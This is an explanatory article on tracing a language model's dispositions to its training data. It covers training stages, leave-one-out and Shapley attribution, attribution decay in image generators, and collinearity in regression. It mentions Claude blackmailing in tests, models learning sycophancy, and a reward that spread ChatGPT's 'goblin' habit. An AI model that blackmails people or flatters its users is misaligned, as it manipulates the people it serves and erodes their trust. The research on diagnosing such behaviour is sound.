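# Tracing an AI model's dispositions to their training sources, and when the source cannot be identified

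## What is being traced, and to what

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. Its habits come from training, in which an algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers, the model's parameters, until the output fits a huge set of examples. When a finished model flatters its users, leans to one political side or resorts to blackmail in a test, the behaviour can't be traced to a line of code that someone wrote. Attribution means finding out what in the training made that behaviour likely.

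### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, and each stage starts from the parameters the previous one produced. Commercial developers publish little about their data, so open projects give the clearest view of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data for every stage.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of text. Olmo 3's pretraining text was up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about 76% from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from computer code. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Many developers then train the model for a shorter period on selected material, a stage called midtraining. Olmo 3's midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens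 already contains instructions with answers and worked reasoning, which are the main material of the later stages.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate example answers to prompts. The smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model learned from about 2.3 million examples. Other language models, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated the reasoning in those examples.

Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method. The preference need not be a person's. For the Olmo 3 reasoning models, the team took the answer marked better from a large model and the one marked worse from a small model of the same family, without anyone comparing the two.

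In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Olmo 3's reasoning models were trained this way on roughly 105,000 prompts. Programs checked the maths and code answers, and another language model graded open-ended chat.

These stages share some of their data. WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, supplies prompts for SFT, preference optimisation and RL. Tülu 3, an older fine-tuning dataset, is used in both midtraining and RL. Attributing a disposition to SFT is therefore a different claim from attributing it to a particular dataset, and either claim could be true without the other.

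### Measuring a disposition

Here, a disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many prompts. One flattering reply is weak evidence of a disposition to flatter, because the model picks its words partly at random. Researchers usually write a set of prompts that could elicit the behaviour, collect the model's answers, have a judge mark each one, and report a rate or an average score. The judge can be a person or a simple word count, but very often it is another language model with written instructions.

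Even knowing only the training stage at which a rate changes can be informative. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) tests for advice in which warmth displaces help with what the person was trying to achieve. On one family of prompts, the base version of OLMo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor, failed in this way 52.3% of the time. The rate was still 52.3% after SFT and fell to 13.8% after DPO.

A rate also needs a margin of error. If a model misbehaves on 14% of 1,000 independent prompts, the 95% interval extends about two percentage points either way; with 100 prompts, it extends nearly seven. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) ran about 7,680 trials at each of four Olmo 3 checkpoints to measure how well the model distinguishes sound sources from unsound ones. After SFT, its score for spotting incoherent descriptions of a method was 0.44, with an interval from 0.42 to 0.47. Its score for spotting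 fabricated statistics was 0.02, with an interval that included zero, so there was no clear evidence that the model could spot them at that stage.

The judge also introduces errors. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two OpenAI models judge identical answers fifty times and found that a verdict can change from one run to the next. Averaging over more trials reduces this variation but not a consistent bias, such as favouring whichever answer comes first.

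### Sources and value sources

A source is any part of training to which somebody might assign a disposition. It can be a single document, such as a web page, or a dataset, such as WildChat. It can also be a kind of text scattered through the corpus, such as writing about AI, which *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) treats as a cause of how AI models behave, or an entire training stage, such as DPO in the advice example. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes sources as small as single tokens and notes that most of the literature works with individual training examples. Individual examples are probably too small a unit to start from when tracing a broad trait like flattery.

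A value source is a source that carries a particular set of values. It can be a document, such as a developer's written statement of principles; a dataset, such as one group's survey answers; a kind of text, such as fiction about AI; or a training stage, such as a preference stage in which one group of people picks the better answers. Developers already worry about value sources. For example, when Ettinger and colleagues used reasoning from other models for SFT, they filtered out examples that reflected Chinese political values.

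### A claim about a model that does not exist

Training data attribution means estimating how a model's behaviour would change if given training data were removed, added or reweighted. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, give the simplest version, the change that follows when someone deletes an example and trains again. For a source S in a training set D, and a measured rate m:

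effect of S = (average m after training on D) − (average m after training on D without S)

Suppose a model flatters in 30% of tests, and the same training without one dataset would have produced a model that flatters in 12%. The dataset's effect is 18 percentage points. The second model is the counterfactual, the model that would have resulted from a stated change in training. Usually nobody has trained it, and most methods in this field estimate its behaviour without training it. Estimating is harder with RL because the model generates its own later training data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that changing one early item may change everything the model learns from afterwards.

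Searching the corpus for text that resembles the output is easily confused with finding the data that caused it. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that compare an output with candidate datasets by likelihood or similarity, and calls the resulting attributions probabilistic. A web page may match a flattering reply word for word even though the model would have learned the same phrase from thousands of other pages. The responsible data may also look nothing like the behaviour. *Concept Influence* (2026) studied models that had picked up traits it labels "evil" and "sycophancy" from narrow fine-tuning datasets, one of which consisted of wrong solutions to school maths problems. A search for malicious text would not find those solutions. To check its rankings of training examples, the study removed the highest-scoring ones, retrained, and measured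 the trait again, which directly tests whether the trait depended on them.

An attribution can be correct without explaining why the source had its effect. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found training examples that raised or lowered a model's rate of misaligned behaviour, but could not determine what set them apart from other examples.

### Two fertilisers

Suppose a farmer treats some fields with two fertilisers, always both together, and leaves the other fields alone. The treated crop grows 10 cm taller. The farmer can't tell from this how much of the difference is due to fertiliser A, because the heights would be the same if A added all 10 cm and B did nothing, if each added 5 cm, or if A added 15 cm and B took away 5 cm.

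A quantity is identifiable from a given kind of evidence if enough of that evidence would single out one value. The separate effects of A and B are not identifiable from these fields, but their joint effect is, and "the two together added 10 cm" is a valid finding. A thousand more fields with both fertilisers would make the 10 cm estimate more precise without showing how much each fertiliser contributed. A few fields with A alone would begin to separate the two effects.

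*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) observes that results from a single sequence of training stages cannot separate the current stage's effects from what the model inherited. It therefore compares five training paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO, SFT followed by an RL method called GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. This separates the effects of DPO and GRPO quite well. But every path begins with SFT, which the model needs to learn the answer format, so no path shows what DPO would do to a model without SFT.

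### Three obstacles

The fertiliser problem is an instance of collinearity, in which candidate sources rise and fall together. Perfect collinearity is rare in practice. More often, the sources nearly always occur together, as if the farmer had forgotten B on one field in a hundred. The estimate of B's effect then depends entirely on those few fields. More data of the same kind does help here, but the amount needed grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) derives this result for the input features of a model. In ordinary linear regression, two sources with a correlation of 0.99 require about fifty times as many runs for the same precision as uncorrelated sources would.

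Redundancy looks similar but is a different problem, because it remains even when the evidence is complete. Suppose either fertiliser is enough by itself, and the farmer has tried every combination: no fertiliser adds nothing, A alone adds 10 cm, B alone adds 10 cm, and both together add 10 cm. On a field with both, removing A changes nothing, and neither does removing B, so a test that removes one source at a time would find that neither caused the growth. Testing more fields can't help, because the farmer already knows what every combination does. The remaining question is what it means to say that the growth happened because of one of the fertilisers.

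Web text is highly redundant. After a first round of filtering, Ettinger and colleagues found that 67% of their web documents were exact duplicates, and a further pass marked 23% of the rest as near-copies. Deleting copies still leaves the pages that make the same point in different words. Consistent with this, Hammoudeh and Lowd report that a group of related examples can have a much larger effect than the sum of its members' individual effects.

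Noise also makes two training runs on identical data differ a little, since each starts from random parameters and takes its examples in random order. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) therefore treats a dataset as determining a distribution of possible models, and any actual model as one draw from it. An interval computed from repeated prompts to one model doesn't capture this variation.

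Repeating the training runs reduces noise, and four times as many runs halve the error, but this can take a lot of compute. To measure the effect of removing each of 50 training examples, *LoRIF* (2026) trained a model on the full dataset and on each of the 50 reduced datasets, using 50 random seeds for each, or 2,550 runs in all. This was feasible only because the model was GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards.

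In practice, nobody knows in advance which obstacle they face. If someone removes a dataset, retrains once and sees no change, the dataset may be irrelevant, another source may produce the same disposition, or the effect may be too small to distinguish from noise. Retraining with more random seeds would show whether noise was hiding an effect, but detecting redundancy requires removing several sources at once.

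### Who wants to know

Developers want attributions so that they can remove faults. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one example. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company later found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or nearly eighty times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. It then compared RL outputs with and without creature words, and found that the reward meant to encourage nerdiness scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. The word also spread to ordinary conversations, and the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with creature words.

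This is a good investigation, and the habit very likely started with the reward. However, OpenAI does not describe training a second model without that reward, which would have tested the explanation directly. To fix the habit, OpenAI removed the reward and also filtered creature words out of the training data. Doing both makes sense if the goal is to reduce mentions of goblins, but the result won't show how much each step contributed.

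Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, considered three ways that training could explain Claude's blackmail in tests. In two of them, the cause was something the training contained, and in the third it was something missing from the safety training. Filtering data would be a reasonable response to the first two but would do little about the third.

Auditors, by contrast, need to establish who is answerable for a behaviour. It matters to them whether a political lean came from web text that every developer uses or from a dataset that a single company commissioned. Pang and colleagues give accountability and the diagnosis of bias as central reasons for tracing outputs to data.

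Finally, researchers ask whose values a model holds and when it acquired them. *Value Drifts* (2025) measured models' stances on topics such as abortion and found that SFT largely set them. Three preference-optimisation methods, run on two popular datasets, then changed them very little. In the advice example from *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, SFT had no effect and DPO produced the change. These results don't contradict each other, because the dispositions, models and preference data were all different, but they cast doubt on any general claim about which stage sets a model's values. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), which followed 29 model lineages through training, adds to that doubt. In several lineages, the final pattern of giving in to a user's opinion was largely in place after DPO, while in the largest OLMo 2 model most of it appeared only during RL.

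## Saying what "because of this data" means

"The model flatters because of this dataset" is a causal claim that can mean several things, and the same set of training runs can make it true in one sense and false in another. Anyone making an attribution therefore has to decide first which models to compare and what difference between them would count.

Suppose a behaviour appears in a model that learned from sources A and B, among others. "A caused the behaviour" then has at least four readings:

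- Removing A lessens the behaviour. A model trained on everything except A shows less of it, and the size of the drop is A's leave-one-out effect.
- Adding A alone produces the behaviour. A model that has neither source doesn't show it, and the same model with A does.
- A receives a share of the credit. Of 40 percentage points, say, 20 belong to A and 20 to B.
- A was necessary given the rest. With every other source still in place, the behaviour would not have appeared without A.

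Saying that a dataset was necessary for a behavior is a stronger claim than saying that the behavior would have been weaker without it. In the earlier example, the dataset raised flattery from 12% to 30%, but the model would still have flattered without it. The dataset was necessary only for flattery above some level, such as 20%, and anyone who claims necessity has to state that level.

"Alone" also needs a definition. A model trained only on preference pairs couldn't form a sentence, so adding a source alone has to mean adding it to an agreed starting point, such as a particular base model. Removal needs a definition too, because the data can be either deleted or replaced. The retraining test in *LoRIF* deletes the example, so one training step uses seven examples instead of eight. In a test on image generators, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024) replaces the removed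 image with an all-black one. The choice hardly matters for a single example. But when a dataset makes up a third of fine-tuning, deleting it makes the training run much shorter, while replacing it adds a new source with its own effects.

### Two sources and forty points

Two invented cases show how far the readings of "because of this data" can differ. In both, a model that has learned from neither source A nor source B never flatters, and a model that has learned from both flatters in 40% of tests. In the redundant case, either source alone is enough to produce the full 40%, perhaps because each contains plenty of answers that praise the user. In the joint case, neither source has any effect without the other. For example, the model might learn from A to guess what the user believes, and from B to agree with any belief it can identify.

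| | Redundant case | Joint case |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery with neither source | 0% | 0% |
| Flattery with A alone | 40% | 0% |
| Flattery with B alone | 40% | 0% |
| Flattery with both | 40% | 40% |
| Leave-one-out effect of A and of B | 0 and 0 | 40 and 40 |
| Effect of adding A alone and B alone | 40 and 40 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley value of A and of B | 20 and 20 | 20 and 20 |
| Was A necessary, given B? | No | Yes |

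The leave-one-out effects add up to 0 in the redundant case and 80 in the joint case, although both have 40 points to explain. The Shapley value avoids this mismatch. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payout among players who earned it together. Brandsæter and Glad (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, apply it to training data by treating subsets of the data as the players and the model's prediction as the payout. A source's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the result when sources are added one at a time, taken over all possible orders.

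With two sources there are only two orders. A comes first in one of them, where it contributes whatever it adds alone, and second in the other, where it contributes whatever would be lost by removing it. So:

Shapley value of A = ½ × (effect of adding A alone) + ½ × (leave-one-out effect of A)

The Shapley value is half of 40 plus half of 0 in the redundant case, and half of 0 plus half of 40 in the joint case, so it is 20 in both. It is also 20 if each source adds 20 points regardless of the other. The value therefore doesn't show which of the three cases holds. A developer who deletes A hoping to remove 20 points of flattery will remove none in the redundant case and all 40 in the joint case.

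The Shapley value has advantages as a way of dividing credit. The shares add up to the total, two sources that always contribute equally get equal shares, and a source that never changes anything gets nothing. If the measured behaviour is the sum of two others, each source's share is the sum of its shares for those two. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 that no other rule has all these properties. They make the division fair, but the shares do not necessarily predict what happens when someone removes a source.

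Reporting both the effect of adding each source alone and its leave-one-out effect keeps information that the average loses. The sources overlap if the first effect is larger, and they reinforce each other if the second is larger. With two sources this takes no extra training, because the Shapley calculation already requires all four models. The number of models doubles with each added source, reaching 1,024 for ten sources and over a million for twenty. Brandsæter and Glad therefore average over a random sample of orders instead of all of them.

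Someone acting in bad faith could also choose the reading that suits them. In the redundant case, a company that supplied A could truthfully report that removing its data changes nothing, while a critic could report, just as truthfully, that the data produces the whole behaviour on its own. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns of a similar risk that someone could pick whichever method of estimating influence supports their claim, despite negative results from the others. Announcing the comparison before running it prevents much of this selective reporting.

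### Many examples that do the same job

A corpus can contain thousands of pages that make the same point. In *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, Bai and Zhi (2026) work out how both measures behave in an idealised version of this situation. They divide the training examples into modes, groups of examples that are interchangeable for the model. One example covers a mode, and further examples of the same mode add nothing. The weight of a mode is the error the model would make if the training data contained no examples of that mode.

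If a mode contains two or more examples, each has a leave-one-out value of zero, because the others still cover the mode when it is removed. Each example's Shapley value is the mode's weight divided by the number of examples in the mode, because an example contributes only in orderings where it comes first among them, and each is equally likely to come first.

If a mode has a weight of 40 and two examples, each example gets 20, as in the redundant case above. If it has 1,000 web pages instead, each page gets 0.04. If the data also includes one unusual page that is the only member of a mode with a weight of 1, both measures rank that page above each of the thousand, although the thousand together account for forty times as much. A list of the most influential single examples could therefore miss the main cause of a behaviour because that cause has many copies.

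The Shapley values stay the same if the model needs more than one example, which is more realistic for dispositions, since a language model is unlikely to become a flatterer by reading one page. Suppose the model starts to flatter only once it has seen 300 of the thousand pages. Removing one page still changes nothing, and each page's Shapley value is still 0.04, a thousandth of the total, because each page is equally likely to be the 300th in a random order. If the model needs all thousand, removing any page stops the flattery, so every page has a leave-one-out value of 40, but its Shapley value is still 0.04.

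Real training is more gradual, and leave-one-out effects are probably more often tiny than exactly zero. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* illustrates this with a small neural network trained on a dataset about concrete. The spread of outputs across training runs looked almost the same whichever single example was left out, and the correlation between predicted and measured effects was close to zero. Small differences appeared only in averages over a very large number of runs, and the study's method could partly predict them.

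Bai and Zhi also tested how well such scores work for choosing training data. In an artificial task with ten classes and room for only ten training examples, picking the examples with the highest leave-one-out scores gave an accuracy of 26%. Random picking gave 60%, picking the highest Shapley values gave 62%, and a method that covered as many modes as possible gave 90%. When the researchers added noise that made the examples less redundant, the advantage of covering modes disappeared. They don't claim that their assumptions hold exactly for real data, and their experiments measure the accuracy of classifiers, not the character of chatbots. But the reason leave-one-out fails here is simple, and it should apply wherever examples can stand in for one another.

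### Attribution decay in image generators

The largest direct study of leave-one-out effects is Dai and Gifford's *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (*Nature Communications*, 2026). They studied diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps, and asked how much a generated image would change if the model had never seen a given part of its training data. Measuring this by retraining requires a new model for each part removed, which is infeasible for a training set of 160,000 images.

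The researchers avoided retraining by building each generator as an ensemble, a set of smaller diffusion models whose predictions are averaged at every step. Each source in the training data gets a string of zeros and ones, and a component trains on the source only if the string has a one in that component's position. To remove a source, the researchers switch off every component that trained on it. Because the strings are all different but contain the same number of ones, every other source still has at least one working component that learned from it. This method needs few components. The 2024 version of the study usually used 22, which allows 705,432 different strings with eleven ones.

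The team then regenerated the image from the same starting noise, leaving out one source each time. The image's counterfactual radius is the largest change that any removal produced. A small radius means no single source made much difference to that image.

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections. The average radius shrank as the number of training images grew, a pattern they call attribution decay. It roughly follows an inverse power law, in which each tenfold increase in data shrinks the radius by about the same factor. The law fits well when the distance between images is measured pixel by pixel (R² = 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit) and more loosely when measured by content (0.59).

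Removing a larger source also had less effect as the training set grew. In six of the ensembles, a source was every photograph of one person, and in two it was every work by one artist. One ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks produced a picture whose closest match in the training set was a view of Castel Gandolfo by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's work left the picture largely unchanged. In an ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks, removing all work by the painter of the closest match clearly changed the picture.

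The decay may come from the unusual design of the ensembles. Removing one source switches off about half the components, and components that have seen more data may agree more with one another, so losing half of them would matter less whatever the source was. To check the result without ensembles, the researchers retrained ordinary diffusion models on handwritten digits, leaving out one image at a time. This took 1,282 models, and the radius was again smaller with 1,024 training images than with 256. The check avoids the problem, but it covers only one simple kind of image and a fourfold increase in data, so the evidence for larger training sets still comes from the ensembles.

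One image is also a smaller fraction of a larger dataset, so removing it should matter less anyway. To control for this, Dai and Gifford divided the digits at random into 96 lots and removed one lot at a time, which kept the removed fraction constant. The radius still shrank as the training set grew from 256 to 8,192 images. Redundancy would explain this well, because a random lot from a large collection contains little that the other 95 lots lack. Dai and Gifford suspect redundancy but present it as a conjecture.

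### Does "unattributable" mean that nothing was responsible?

In *When AI art has no author* (2026), MIT's own account of the work, Dai argues that data did not affect an output if removing it leaves the output unchanged. If this is true of every piece of data, he adds, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one of them. That follows if "because of this data" means that removing the data would change the output. But by the same argument, neither A nor B affected the model in the redundant case, even though each produces 40 points of flattery by itself and a model with neither never flatters.

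The ensemble experiments remove only one source at a time, so they can't show whether a painter whose removal changes nothing was irrelevant or redundant. Distinguishing the two would require removing several painters together, or training a model on one of them without the others. Dai and Gifford accept that their findings don't rule out attribution to larger groups. In their earlier study, for example, removing every image of one class, such as a particular digit, generally made both the ensembles and retrained models produce that class less often.

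Nobody has shown attribution decay in large language models, and MIT describes the question as open. Dai and Gifford think decay is likely in other types of model because redundancy is a property of the data. Web text is full of repetition. But they measure changes to one output, not how often a behavior appears across many prompts. A source could turn 2% of a model's answers into flattery while leaving almost any particular answer unchanged. Decay also depends on the amount of data. A fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples is closer in size to the small collections, where single sources still mattered, than to a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens.

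### A few examples or very many

Most work on data attribution starts from the opposite assumption, that particular behaviours of a model come from particular training examples. *LMD3* (Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "data attribution hypothesis" and points out that it rests on an unstated assumption that the responsible set is small compared with the whole corpus. If it isn't, a ranked list of examples will be either very long or very incomplete.

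Sometimes the set contains only one example. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) describes an image of a cat labelled "chair". A model may call this cat a chair if it trained on the image, but not otherwise, because nothing else in the data teaches the mistake. An example's memorisation score is the effect of training on it on the model's answer to that same example. Dai and Gifford cite earlier work in which large image generators also memorised, producing near-identical copies of training images at a rate of around one in a million. Such a copy may well be attributable even when the training set is enormous.

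Kirchenbauer and colleagues deliberately created a concentrated cause. They took 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and mixed paraphrases or exact copies of them into about 100,000 fine-tuning examples. The model, Llama 2 7B, got better at the leaked questions. The gain increased with more paraphrases and with exact copies. Each question had at most four leaked versions, so a handful of examples can clearly change how a model answers a particular question.

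The same team found a much weaker pattern in ordinary pretraining data, using the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and a corpus of about 3.5 billion text segments. The model predicted a text slightly better if the corpus contained many close neighbours of it. When the researchers instead used a random sample of the corpus to estimate how crowded the surrounding region was, the relationship reversed. These results are correlations, since nobody removed the neighbours and retrained the model, so they are weaker evidence than the results from the leaked questions. They suggest that the influence of naturally occurring similar text is small and hard to isolate.

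Good results for attribution methods don't show that causes are concentrated, either. Dai and Gifford observe that researchers usually test these methods by removing large amounts of supposedly influential data and checking that the model changes. A method can pass this test even when no single example matters. The top-ranked examples may also closely resemble one another. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) notes that the most influential examples often form clusters, and earlier researchers have tried to correct for this by rewarding variety. If the top ten examples are nearly identical, they are evidence that one kind of text influenced the model, not that there were ten separate causes.

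The evidence favours concentrated causes for memorised images, leaked answers and isolated errors, where little else in the data could have the same effect. For a broad disposition such as flattery, which countless texts could encourage, diffuse causes are the better guess, though the direct evidence comes mostly from images. The answer also depends heavily on how large a unit counts as one source. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins very likely came from a single reward, so its cause looks concentrated when we compare parts of the training process. It looks diffuse when we compare training examples, because the reward acted through a great many outputs, and removing any one of them would probably not have changed the habit.

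## Checking whether the candidate sources can be separated

Before estimating how much each source contributed, an investigator can check whether the training runs can separate the sources. The check requires a table of how much of each source went into each run, but no measurements of behaviour. The mathematics is taught in ordinary courses on linear regression.

The usual starting point is to write the behaviour as a linear function of the source amounts. With two sources:

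score = baseline + a × (amount of A) + b × (amount of B) + noise

The effect a is the number of points that one more unit of A adds, and b is the corresponding number for B. Each training run gives one equation of this kind. Least squares, the standard method, picks the baseline and effects that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and measured scores.

This invented example has three runs and no noise. The amounts are in thousands of documents. The score is an average on a scale where positive numbers mean flattering the user and negative numbers mean contradicting the user needlessly.

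| Run | Amount of A | Amount of B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 15 |

The score rises in exact proportion to the amounts, so the baseline must be zero. Every run has twice as much B as A, so all three equations reduce to a + 2b = 5, and any pair of effects that satisfies this equation fits all three runs perfectly.

| Effects (a, b) | Prediction for 4 of A and 8 of B | Prediction for 3 of A and no B |
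|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 20 | 15 |
| (1, 2) | 20 | 3 |
| (0, 2.5) | 20 | 0 |
| (−5, 5) | 20 | −15 |

All four answers give the same prediction for a larger corpus with the same proportions. For a corpus without B, their predictions range from 15 to −15. If a developer deleted B from run 3, the flattery could therefore stay the same, disappear, or turn into needless contradiction, and the three runs fit each outcome equally well.

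### Rank and estimable combinations

The rank of the table is the number of source columns left after removing, one at a time, each column that is a linear combination of those remaining. Here B is always twice A, so the rank is one, but there are two effects to find. *Theory of Linear Models* (Gilmour, 2020) gives the general rule that the data determine every effect separately only if the rank equals the number of unknowns. An unknown baseline adds one to that number and a column of ones to the table.

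The rank can't exceed the number of runs, so five models aren't enough to separate ten sources. As with the two fertilisers, more evidence of the same kind doesn't help. Repeating the three runs with new random seeds would only add copies of the old rows, which doesn't raise the rank.

Some questions can still be answered when the rank is low. A combination of effects is estimable if the runs determine its value. Gilmour lists several equivalent conditions, including that every least-squares solution gives the same value for the combination. With two sources, you can check this by hand by finding a change to the effects that leaves every prediction the same, then seeing whether it alters the combination. Here, one such change is raising a by 2 and lowering b by 1. It leaves a + 2b at 5, so that combination is estimable. It alters a, b, a + b and a − b, so the runs don't determine either effect,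 their sum, or which is larger.

Even the direction of an effect can be unknown. Tibshirani (2012) points out in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* that when the rank is too low, at least one variable has a positive effect in one least-squares solution and a negative effect in another.

Similarly, the effect of a source that never varies can't be isolated. Gilmour gives the example of a predictor with the same value in every observation. The data determine the sum of the baseline and that predictor's contribution, but not the contribution alone. In the study of five training paths, every path included SFT, so its contribution could not be separated from the baseline.

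*Estimation and Inference with Non-full-rank Models* lists three ways to proceed when the rank is too low: rewrite the model with fewer parameters, add constraints, or limit the conclusions to estimable combinations. In the example, rewriting the model would mean treating one part of A and two parts of B as a single source with an effect of 5, a modest claim that the runs support. Adding the constraint a = b would give A and B separate effects of 1.67 each, but that equal split would come from the constraint, not the runs.

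Full rank doesn't mean the linear model is right. The previous section's redundant and joint cases each had four models, one for every combination of A and B, which is enough to estimate a baseline and two effects. Least squares gives each source an effect of 20 in both cases, the same as its Shapley value. In the redundant case, it predicts 50% flattery from a model with both sources, but the true rate is 40%. Detecting the overlap requires another column for the two sources together, and each added column requires runs that can separate it from the rest.

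### Penalties as hidden choices

Software often returns a single answer even when the rank is too low, because many methods penalise large effects. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared effects, and lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values. If the penalty is tiny, the two methods return different answers that both fit the data almost perfectly.

As the penalty shrinks towards zero, ridge converges to (1, 2), the pair with the smallest sum of squares among those satisfying a + 2b = 5. Lasso converges to (0, 2.5), which has the smallest sum of absolute values. An analyst using ridge would report that both sources encourage flattery, while one using lasso would report that A has no effect, although both fitted the same runs equally well.

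The units matter too. Suppose A's documents average 1,000 tokens and B's average 250. In millions of tokens, the amounts of A are still 1, 2 and 3, but those of B are now 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The table shows how each method would divide the 5 points of run 1.

| Unit of measurement | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of documents | A: 1, B: 4 | A: 0, B: 5 |
| Millions of tokens | A: 4, B: 1 | A: 5, B: 0 |

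Switching from documents to tokens moves most or all of the credit from B to A. If analysts first rescale every column to the same spread, as they often do, ridge gives each source 2.5 points, and lasso has no unique answer because any non-negative split does equally well. An equal split is not evidence that the sources had equal effects.

Tibshirani gives an example of a lasso problem with five observations, ten variables and more than one solution. Two algorithms solved it with the same penalty, and one gave the fourth variable a coefficient of 0.497 while the other gave it zero. He shows that this essentially never happens when the variables come from a continuous distribution, but it can happen when they are discrete, and a record of which datasets went into which run is discrete. A unique solution can also be arbitrary, as lasso's answer of (0, 2.5) is when the analyst counts documents.

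Gilmour writes that ridge "allows us to estimate inestimable functions". He calls the method controversial, but particularly useful when there is strong prior knowledge that the effects are not too large. He prefers Bayesian methods, which express such knowledge explicitly as a probability distribution over the effects before seeing the data. In the example, however, the data would still determine only a + 2b. The division between the two sources would come from the prior, no matter how many more runs of the same kind followed. The damping term in influence functions, which a later section explains, raises the same concern.

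### Bounds instead of a single number

Another option is to report every answer that fits the evidence. If neither source can reduce flattery, then a lies between 0 and 5 and b lies between 0 and 2.5. Using the evidence and a stated assumption to narrow the answer to a range, rather than a single value, is called partial identification.

The predicted score for 3 units of A and no B could be anywhere from 0 to 15, which is little help. But the combined effect of one unit of each source is between 2.5 and 5, so we can be confident that adding both would increase flattery. Outside information can narrow these ranges. For example, if a separate experiment showed that a is at least 3, b could be at most 1.

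The assumption that both effects are non-negative is strong. Essays that criticise flattery might well reduce it, and *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* found that some training examples increased misaligned behaviour and others reduced it. Without the assumption there are no bounds, because *a* can be arbitrarily large if *b* is negative enough.

Tibshirani also shows how to calculate upper and lower bounds for each coefficient when lasso has several solutions. These bounds cover only the solutions that the penalty allows. When the analyst counts documents, the bounds would put *a* at exactly 0, while the assumption of non-negative effects allows any value up to 5. Investigators who report a range should therefore state whether it comes from the data or from a penalty.

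### When the sources are nearly collinear

Exact collinearity is easy to detect, but when the sources vary separately by only a little, regression returns a unique answer that may be worthless. Suppose that run 3 had 5.9 units of B instead of 6, and keep the baseline at zero. A score of 14.8 on that run would give effects of (1, 2), a score of 14.9 would give (3, 1), and a score of 14.7 would give (−1, 3). Lowering the score from 14.8 to 14.7 therefore reverses the sign of A's effect, and scores from two random seeds could easily differ by more than that.

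The variance inflation factor (VIF) measures how much this problem increases the uncertainty of an estimate:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

R² is the share of the variation in one source's amount that a regression on the other sources can predict. With two sources, it is the square of their correlation. Huang, in *STAT 224 Lecture 18 Chapter 9 Multicollinearity*, gives the variance of an estimated effect as the variance it would have if the sources were uncorrelated, multiplied by the VIF. The standard error, which sets the width of the margin of error, therefore grows by a factor of the square root of the VIF.

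| Correlation between two sources | VIF | Standard error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 7.1 |

Rules of thumb differ on how high a variance inflation factor (VIF) should be before it causes concern. Penn State's *Detecting Multicollinearity Using Variance Inflation Factors* recommends further investigation above 4 and treats values above 10 as serious. University of Virginia Library's *Addressing Multicollinearity* notes that some statisticians prefer a threshold of 3 or 2. Econometrics notes from UCSD are probably right that no theory supports any particular threshold, since a high VIF does little harm when there are many runs and little noise.

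Working out the expected standard error before training is more informative. Suppose an investigator can do 20 runs, scores have a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds, and the amount of each source has a standard deviation of one unit across runs. If the sources are uncorrelated, the standard error of each effect is about 0.45 points, so an effect of 2 points per unit would be easy to detect. If their correlation is 0.99, the standard error is about 3.2 points, and the same effect would usually be missed. Reducing it to 0.45 points again would take about a thousand runs.

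Huang illustrates the symptoms with data on 70 American schools from 1965. The analysis predicts pupils' achievement from teachers' credentials, the influence of other pupils and the school's facilities, but the correlations among these predictors are between 0.96 and 0.99. Together they explain 21% of the variation in achievement, which is statistically significant, yet none of them is significant individually. The coefficient for facilities is −2.28, which would imply that better facilities lower achievement. Changing one school's facilities score by half a point changes the coefficient to +0.41.

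Each predictor by itself explains 17% to 19% of the variation, nearly as much as all three together. When facilities is the only predictor, its coefficient is 0.93 and its standard error falls from 2.22 to 0.24. But the coefficient now includes whatever the two omitted predictors contributed, so the smaller standard error doesn't make it a better estimate of the effect of facilities alone.

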